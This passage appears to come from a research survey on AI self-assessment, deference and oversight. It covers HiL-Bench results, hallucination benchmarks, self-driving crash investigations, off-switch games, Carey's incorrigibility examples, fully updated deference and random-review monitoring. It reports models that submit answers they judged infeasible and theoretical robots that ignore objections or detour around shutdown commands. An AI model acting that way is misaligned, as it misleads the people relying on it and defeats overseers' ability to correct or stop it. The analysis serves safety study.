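The share of gaps that an agent asked about is the closest counterpart to a robot monitor's detection rate. Results look less dramatic on this measure than on the pass rate, which is all-or-nothing. The database tasks have four gaps on average. An agent that finds each gap with probability 0.61 finds all four in about 14 per cent of attempts, and has about a 36 per cent chance of finding all four at least once in three independent attempts. That is close to Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate of 39 per cent, so finding only some of the gaps may explain most of its drop in pass rate.

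Trinh and colleagues also penalise needless questions. Their Ask-F1 score combines the share of gaps that the agent asks about (recall) with the share of its questions that target a gap (precision):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of 8 per cent, and scores 14.5 per cent. But since every task contains gaps, the benchmark doesn't show how often an agent would interrupt someone whose instructions were complete.

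Most of the gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of them when it had access to the database, but only 11 per cent when it had just the task description. A single round of questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

### Not noticing a gap, and noticing it without asking

An agent may fail to ask for help because it has not noticed that anything is missing, or it may notice and carry on anyway. To tell these cases apart, Trinh and colleagues had another language model classify more than 3,600 records of failed attempts.

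The GPT models mostly failed to detect their own errors. In the database tasks, wrong beliefs accounted for between 76 and 89 per cent of their reasoning failures, and being able to ask for help made little difference. In one case, GPT-5.4's instructions stated that the database had no "economic_resilience" column, but the model used that column to look up "stable economic conditions". In another, it had to find badges for mentorship but searched for badges of any kind.

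Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. The paper reports that the model recognised that it was stuck but still submitted an answer in 45 per cent of its alignment failures, meaning cases where it pursued the wrong goal or invented information. That figure comes from 20 attempts in which the model had no means of asking for help, so it can't show a decision not to ask. With a tool for asking available, the figure was 40 per cent, or 8 attempts out of 20.

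By the same classification, GPT-5.3-Codex submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong in 12 of 34 alignment failures with the tool, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 35. Like Claude, both disregarded warning signs, but only Claude stated outright that a task was infeasible. Each model had 83 to 98 reasoning failures under the same conditions, so failing to notice an error seems to be more common than ignoring evidence of one.

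If an agent notices a gap but doesn't ask for help, a stricter instruction to ask or a lower threshold for asking may be enough. If it doesn't notice the gap, there may be no signal to compare against a threshold. The written reasoning doesn't always show which of these happened, because a model may be uncertain without writing it down. Some of the missing requests that HiL-Bench counts may therefore not be confident errors.

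### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it received a further reward equal to the share of the gaps it had found. None of the reward depended on solving the task.

The size of these rewards determines how readily the model should ask. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 at once and adds 0.25 at the end. If p is the probability that the question succeeds, asking pays when

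0.55p > 0.1(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 0.15. A larger penalty for irrelevant questions would raise this value, much as a higher threshold makes a gate send fewer requests.

After training on 120 tasks, the model found more of the gaps in 30 new tasks, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more of the tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues infer that it learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve by itself. It might instead have learned only that tasks in this format always have several gaps. Testing it on tasks without gaps would help decide between these explanations.

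This training avoids the missing-label loop. The researchers made the gaps themselves, so a gap the model never asked about still lowered its final reward.

Newer models do much better on this benchmark. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with a score of 79.7. Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 77.3, and GPT-6 Astra had 65.3. On the same list, Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 and GPT-5.4 has 9.7. The scores are probably pass rates, but they are comparable only with one another, because Claude Opus 4.6's score is well above the 24 per cent in the paper.

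The large gap of early 2026 was therefore not a fixed limit of language models. But the improvement is uneven, and Mistral Large 4, one of the latest additions, scores only 35.3. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them. Even the leader fails about a fifth of the time, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether it failed to ask or asked and then used the answer poorly.

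### Guessing instead of abstaining

A model that answers factual questions can defer in a simpler way, by admitting that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess instead. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Correct answers don't enter into this rate, so it describes only what a model does with questions that it fails to answer correctly.

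Leading models differ widely. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of such questions and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 55 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4 per cent in the October version of the test.

A more accurate model is not necessarily better at abstaining. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79 per cent, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it answers about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly and gives a partial answer or none to the remaining 9 per cent. Wrong answers then make up 12 of the 21 per cent it doesn't get right, a hallucination rate of roughly 57 per cent, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. It makes few errors overall because it answers so many questions correctly.

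A low rate does not prove good self-assessment either. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8 per cent. Judging abstention like a gate also requires knowing how often a model declines questions it could have answered, which correspond to needless takeover requests. The net score partly accounts for this, because a model that declines such a question forgoes a point.

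A wrong answer on this test is not always a confident error either, because the model may have had a usable sign of doubt and guessed anyway. Some of the coding agents did this when they submitted answers to tasks they had recognised as impossible. The gap between 4 and 59 per cent could come from better self-assessment, a greater willingness to act on it, or both.

### Crashes with a late alert or none

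Public investigations of car crashes might show whether confident errors also occur on real roads. A missing alert is not enough to establish a confident error, because the system's internal signal may have been high while another part of the software delayed or suppressed the alert. Only a record of the signal can show whether it was low or high.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what happened inside the system before one crash. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Smart Cities Dive's account of the investigation, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept changing its classification of her and could not predict her path. It recognised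 an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Even then the car did not brake. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. During this second, the system alerted the safety driver and handed over control. The driver had little more than a second to react, and began to brake only after the car had hit the woman.

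The takeover request came late, but the record does not point to a confident error. The system's changing classifications were a sign of trouble several seconds before the alert, but they evidently did not trigger a request to the driver. A score that rises when a system's successive outputs disagree, like the one in Sentinel, might have detected the changes.

A more recent investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver assistance system that the driver must supervise. FSD includes a separate detector that is supposed to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary from the US road safety regulator, counts nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect the impaired visibility or gave no alert until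 immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis found that a later update to the detector might have made a difference in three of the nine.

These nine crashes aren't enough to calculate a detection rate. The investigation covers about 2.4 million cars, but the summary doesn't include how often the detector worked or how often a driver took over in time. NHTSA also suspects that limits in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

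The summary doesn't include the detector's internal readings, so these missing or late alerts can't be confirmed as confident errors. In July 2026, NHTSA was still trying to obtain that information. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla how the system identifies an obscured view, for example by confidence scores or by monitoring the sensors. It also asks how much time passes between when an obstruction appears, when the system detects it, when the alert sounds and when the driver takes over, and which conditions the system can't recognise.

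Tesla's answers may not become public. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), the company redacted the reasons from its reports on two other fatal crashes, in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance switched on.

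## What confident errors mean for deference based on self-assessment

A gate uses self-assessment, a system's own estimate of whether it is right, to determine who acts. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, a machine that is unsure what people want has an incentive to let them stop it, because their decision gives it information it lacks. That incentive also depends on self-assessment, so it can be missing during a confident error, when the machine is not unsure but people need to step in.

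### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, present the argument as a game between a human and a robot. The robot has an action in mind that is worth u to the human. The human knows u. The robot doesn't, but its goal is to do what is best for the human. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields u.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
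- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which yields u, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action if u is positive and switches the robot off if u is negative, so waiting yields u or 0, whichever is larger. A robot that expects its action to be good would otherwise act at once. Its gain from waiting is therefore

E[max(u, 0)] − E[u] = E[max(−u, 0)]

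where E is the average over the robot's own beliefs about u. The gain is the probability of harm multiplied by the average size of that harm. It is never negative, and it is positive if the robot gives any probability at all to harm. This depends on the human's choice being informed. If the off switch worked at random, like a lightning strike, waiting would never be better than the best of the other two options.

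Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, point out that the game covers any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human. The original game has no penalty for asking. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, argue that a realistic game must include one, because a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. With a penalty, the robot asks only if E[max(−u, 0)] exceeds it. A gated learner doesn't normally calculate expected values, but its threshold plays a similar role to the penalty.

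Suppose a robot assigns 99 per cent probability to u = +1 and 1 per cent to u = −10. The expected value of acting is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 and that of asking is 0.99, so asking gains 0.10. If asking carries a penalty of 0.20, the robot acts. If u is in fact −10, it loses 10, whereas it would have lost 0.20 by asking.

The decision to act may still have been right. If 1 per cent of such actions really are harmful, 1,000 of them lead to losses of about 100, while asking every time would lead to losses of 200. The losses are equal when 2 per cent are harmful. If the real share is 5 per cent, acting leads to losses of 500 and asking would be much better, but a robot that still estimates the share at 1 per cent doesn't ask.

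Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who sometimes makes mistakes and a robot whose belief about u is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how steeply the human's probability of allowing the action rises with u, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the human's knowledge. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. As σ² approaches zero, the first term disappears and the robot has no incentive to wait. A robot that took σ² from ensemble disagreement would therefore lose that incentive wherever the members make the same mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

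### Humans who make mistakes or lack information

A very confident robot can also have reason to ignore good advice. Suppose the human makes the right choice with probability r, whatever the value of u. Wängberg and colleagues' analysis implies that free advice is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit lost to mistaken vetoes. For the robot above, this means

0.01 × r × 10 > 0.99 × (1 − r) × 1

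With r = 0.9, the left side is 0.090 and the right side is 0.099, so the robot would not ask someone who is right nine times out of ten, even with no penalty for asking. If the real probability of harm is 5 per cent, the two sides are 0.45 and 0.095, and the robot should certainly ask.

Sometimes a robot should override the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to give the toddler an off switch. But the robot then has to judge the human's reliability as well as its own, and it can be wrong about both.

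Even a perfectly rational human may not know enough for the robot to defer every time. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting some files. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, and only the human knows which system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely:

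| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best response is to allow the code on the new system and forbid it on the old one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, although it then runs old code on a new system a quarter of the time. The assistant makes this error without asking even though its beliefs are accurate, because asking would not have told the human what it knew. Garber and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if either side can tell the other everything it has observed.

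### Carey's counterexamples

The robot uses its own model to calculate the gain from asking, so a faulty model can make that gain look like zero. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs games in which this happens. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a human values from the human's behaviour.

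In the first game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10 per cent of cases, the robot's formula contains a sign error and reads 2 + 52θ. The robot doesn't account for the possibility of this error.

The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, depending on θ, and both are more than the safe action's value of 1. It is uncertain about θ but would take the risky action either way, so it calculates that it would gain nothing by asking. In fact, the risky action is worse than the safe one by 51 when θ is 1, so getting a correct answer from the human would be better than taking the risky action by 25.5 on average. If the human objects, the robot treats the objection as one of the human's rare random slips, because its formula implies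 that no rational person would object.

The sign error and θ = 1 occur together in 5 per cent of cases, and the loss of 50 then lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does. An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown command. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which the shutdown command is unavailable, it does, and the large losses return. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. Giving it just enough reward to offset what it would lose by shutting down works if the detour slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails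 if the detour slightly raises it.

A gated imitation learner doesn't plan ways to avoid its supervisor, so these later games mainly concern agents that pursue goals. The first game applies more widely. Like the learner in the bar example, the faulty robot considers several possibilities, none of which is true.

Carey accepts that the original theorems hold if the robot's model is correct, but argues that an off switch is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed. Gleave, commenting on the joint article with Freedman, replies that any method can fail if engineers implement it wrongly, though some methods are more fragile than others. This fragility is serious for self-assessment because the same mistake can cause the harmful action and remove the robot's reason to ask about it.

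### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed a related objection, the problem of fully updated deference.

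Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a robot with three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The robot starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. This is strong evidence against the blue paperclip theory, but the robot can't tell which of the other two theories is right.

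Suppose that complete success is worth 1 to the robot, and that people would achieve 0.6 of it if they switched the robot off and continued alone. Guessing between the two theories yields 0.5 on average, so the robot should prefer to let them switch it off. But it could do better by staying on, finding out which theory is right, and acting on it. That yields 1, minus whatever is lost through the delay. Once the robot has learned everything it can, it no longer expects to gain anything from asking. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

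This may do no harm if the robot ends up with the right answer, but it is dangerous if the robot becomes certain of a wrong one. In Gleave's example, a robot is convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When the owner asks for chocolate, the robot may attribute the request to a bias against admitting to plain tastes.

Astral Codex Ten reports several replies from Stuart Russell, one of the designers of the off-switch game. He argues that programming a machine to learn human values is real progress over writing them down by hand, just as writing a square-root algorithm is easier than working out the root of a trillion-digit number in one's head. Yudkowsky agrees that this is progress towards a machine that wants the right things, but answers that a learning rule that arrives at the wrong goal does nothing to make the machine accept shutdown. Russell also maintains that a robot that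 starts with a weak prior and converges gradually would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the robot's prior includes the truth and whether the robot still gives the truth some weight when people intervene.

Gated learners can similarly stop requesting takeovers without resisting anyone. Requests are supposed to become rarer with training, even in Cohen and colleagues' method, so a learner that has stopped making them may have mastered the task or learned a shortcut.

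### Making the agent less certain

One reply to these objections is to give the agent a wider prior, so that it considers more ways it could be wrong. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that infers a human's values from the human's orders and may disobey them. The human's values depend on ten features of each action. When the robot's model lacked some of these features, it obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. When the model contained extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than with the correct model and still did better than one that obeyed every order.

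Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the human's first ten orders and checks how often its model, having seen only one order, would have followed that order. This should happen nearly always, and if it doesn't, the robot obeys every later order. In the simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't.

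Carey describes a robot that would pass such a test and still fail. Its model doesn't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and whenever it decides to perform "the" action, it performs the bad one. The human keeps ordering the good action, so the robot predicts every order correctly and passes. After the trial period, it repeats the bad action indefinitely. This resembles the CoinRun agent whose internal features apparently left out the coin, since in both cases the missing distinction affects both the action and the check on it.

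Extra doubt can also make a robot ask too often. If the robot in the first example raises its estimate of the probability of harm from 1 to 5 per cent, it always asks. That is sensible if 5 per cent is right, but if the true figure is 1 per cent, it spends 200 to avoid losses of 100. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot needs some uncertainty to keep its off switch when the human isn't fully rational. Uncertainty is not sufficient, though, because the robot also has to be uncertain about the right things.

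A second reply is pessimism, or planning for the worst case among several hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that keeps enough of its most probable world models for their combined probability to exceed a threshold β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It tends to let a mentor act instead when the mentor seems likely to achieve more than this worst-case result. If the agent's initial set of models includes the true one and β is high enough, the agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers never thought to forbid it. In general, the required calculations are intractable.

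A pessimistic agent's decision still depends on its confidence. In a simplified version of the earlier example, the agent gives 99 per cent of its belief to a model in which the action is worth +1, and 1 per cent to a model in which it is worth −10. With β = 0.95, the first model's weight exceeds β, so the agent ignores the second model and acts. With β = 0.995, the agent has to include both models, and it doesn't act because the worst case is −10. If the agent gives a harmful possibility zero weight, that possibility has no effect at any β.

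### Deferring regardless of confidence

A third reply is to make deference independent of the agent's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this for a version of the off-switch game, using a set of rewards that account for whether the off switch still works. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the approach as lexicographic, meaning the agent satisfies higher-ranked goals first and uses lower-ranked ones only to break ties. If preserving the off switch ranks above the task, no amount of confidence about the task can outweigh it.

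Carey suggests a small, separate shutdown module. Engineers can verify its few lines of code much more easily than everything the agent believes. The module should work even if there are large errors elsewhere in the system, and the agent should have no incentive to remove or avoid it.

Both proposals make the agent easier to stop, but neither provides a way to know when to stop it. A car that stops whenever it is told to can still turn the wrong way without warning, so someone or something other than the learner has to notice the error.

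### Random checks

The simplest check that the learner doesn't control is to review its actions at random. If each step has an independent probability q of review, the probability that at least one review falls within an error lasting n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 5 per cent, the results are as follows:

| Length of the error | Probability that a review sees it |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 5% |
| 20 steps | 64% |
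| 45 steps | 90% |
| 100 steps | 99.4% |

These figures don't depend on how confident the learner is or how familiar the situation looks. Random checks of this kind helped the CoinRun agent more than requests based on its action probabilities. The checks also provide the unrequested labels that intermittent quantile tracking needs.

The reviews have to be spread out. A supervisor who watches one continuous hour in every twenty also reviews 5 per cent of the steps, but has only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing any given 20-step error if the hour contains many thousands of steps.

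The same formula applies to a recurring one-step error. If a robot makes the same wrong movement once per run, reviewers will almost certainly catch it within 100 runs. On average, it happens 19 times before a reviewer sees it. If each occurrence does 0.1 units of harm, the total harm before discovery is about 2, and a correction then prevents all later occurrences. If the first occurrence kills someone, there is a 95 per cent chance that no one reviews that step in time, and a later correction can't undo the death.

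Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two driving agents, one that gets a new car after every crash and another that has only one car. Random checks suit the first agent, but to catch a single one-step error with 95 per cent probability, a supervisor would have to review 95 per cent of the steps, which is nearly constant supervision. Plaut and colleagues' impossibility result generalises the point, since an agent that rarely asks for help needs some way to infer what is safe in one situation from what is safe in others.

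Supervisors can instead approve every action of a type they know is irreversible. If 10 of a surgical robot's 1,000 steps involve cutting, approving all 10 takes less time than reviewing 50 steps at random. But someone has to identify the dangerous steps beforehand. When a pedestrian steps out and a causally confused car doesn't brake, the car is driving on, as it does nearly all the time. A list of irreversible actions wouldn't single out that step unless it also included the pedestrian's presence as a condition.

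Random checks can also test whether the learner's self-assessment is reliable. In the example with a cost of 0.20, acting without asking is worthwhile only if fewer than 2 per cent of the actions are harmful. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a supervisor needs 149 random reviews in a row without a harmful action, which takes about 3,000 steps at a review rate of 5 per cent. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and at a constant rate, so the supervisor must restart the count if the task or surroundings change.

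### Human supervisors and separate monitors

Continuous human monitoring covers the time between random reviews. But a remote supervisor who sees only the learner's camera images loses much of a human's advantage over the learner, because a frozen or obscured camera misleads them both.

Supervisors may also fail to recognise danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may never carry out a complicated sequence of harmful actions by accident, yet fail to recognise one when an agent begins it. Freedman and Gleave add that people find long, conditional plans much harder to judge than single actions. Breaking a plan into small steps makes each judgement easier but requires more judgements.

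Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an example in which even a direct question might not help. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket will give way. The operator can't see this. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent, and values the retrieval at +430 if it is safe and −840 if it isn't. Her expected value is

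0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

so she would let the robot continue even if it asked. Asking costs 100, so the robot, which expects her to say yes, doesn't ask, and the load falls.

The operator can solve this by treating the request itself as a warning. She would then stop the robot, and asking would be worthwhile if the robot thought there was more than a 12 per cent chance (100/840) that she wanted to avoid the accident. Tong's robot knows about the danger, so this isn't a confident error. But when confident errors are possible, an operator who learns to treat requests as warnings may also start to assume that all is well whenever the robot doesn't ask.

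A separately built monitor doesn't get tired, but it can share the learner's mistakes. Suppose that a learner makes 20 confident errors and that a monitor detects 90 per cent of errors in general. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the learner's, it misses about 2 of the 20. If it learned from the same recordings and misses 60 per cent of the errors about which the learner is confident, it misses 12. Its overall detection rate is 90 per cent in both cases, so engineers have to test it on errors that the learner failed to flag. Random reviews are one way to find them.

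Different information helps more than a second copy of the same information, as Sentinel's results with a vision-language model showed.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Errors it can share with the learner | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's own requests | Expert's time when the signal is high | All confident errors, by definition | Needless requests |
| Random human review | Expert's time at a fixed share of steps | Few, if the reviewer has independent information | Misses most brief errors |
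| Continuous human monitoring | A person's full attention | Few, if the person has independent information | Lapses, slow reactions, unfamiliar dangers |
| Separately built monitor | Development, computing and false alarms | Those due to shared data, sensors or assumptions | Late alarms |
| Small verified module | Specifying and verifying it | Few, if it is independent of the learner's model | Covers only what its designers specified |

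The effect of a reviewer's lapses depends on their cause. Suppose a reviewer fails to recognise one error in five. If the lapses are random and independent at each review, the chance of catching an error that lasts 20 steps, with 5 per cent of steps reviewed, falls from 64 to 56 per cent, and more frequent reviews can make up the difference. If instead the reviewer can never recognise a fifth of the errors, perhaps because they look like normal behaviour, the chance falls to 51 per cent. Even reviewing every step would then catch no more than 80 per cent of errors, and catching the rest would require a reviewer or monitor with different information.
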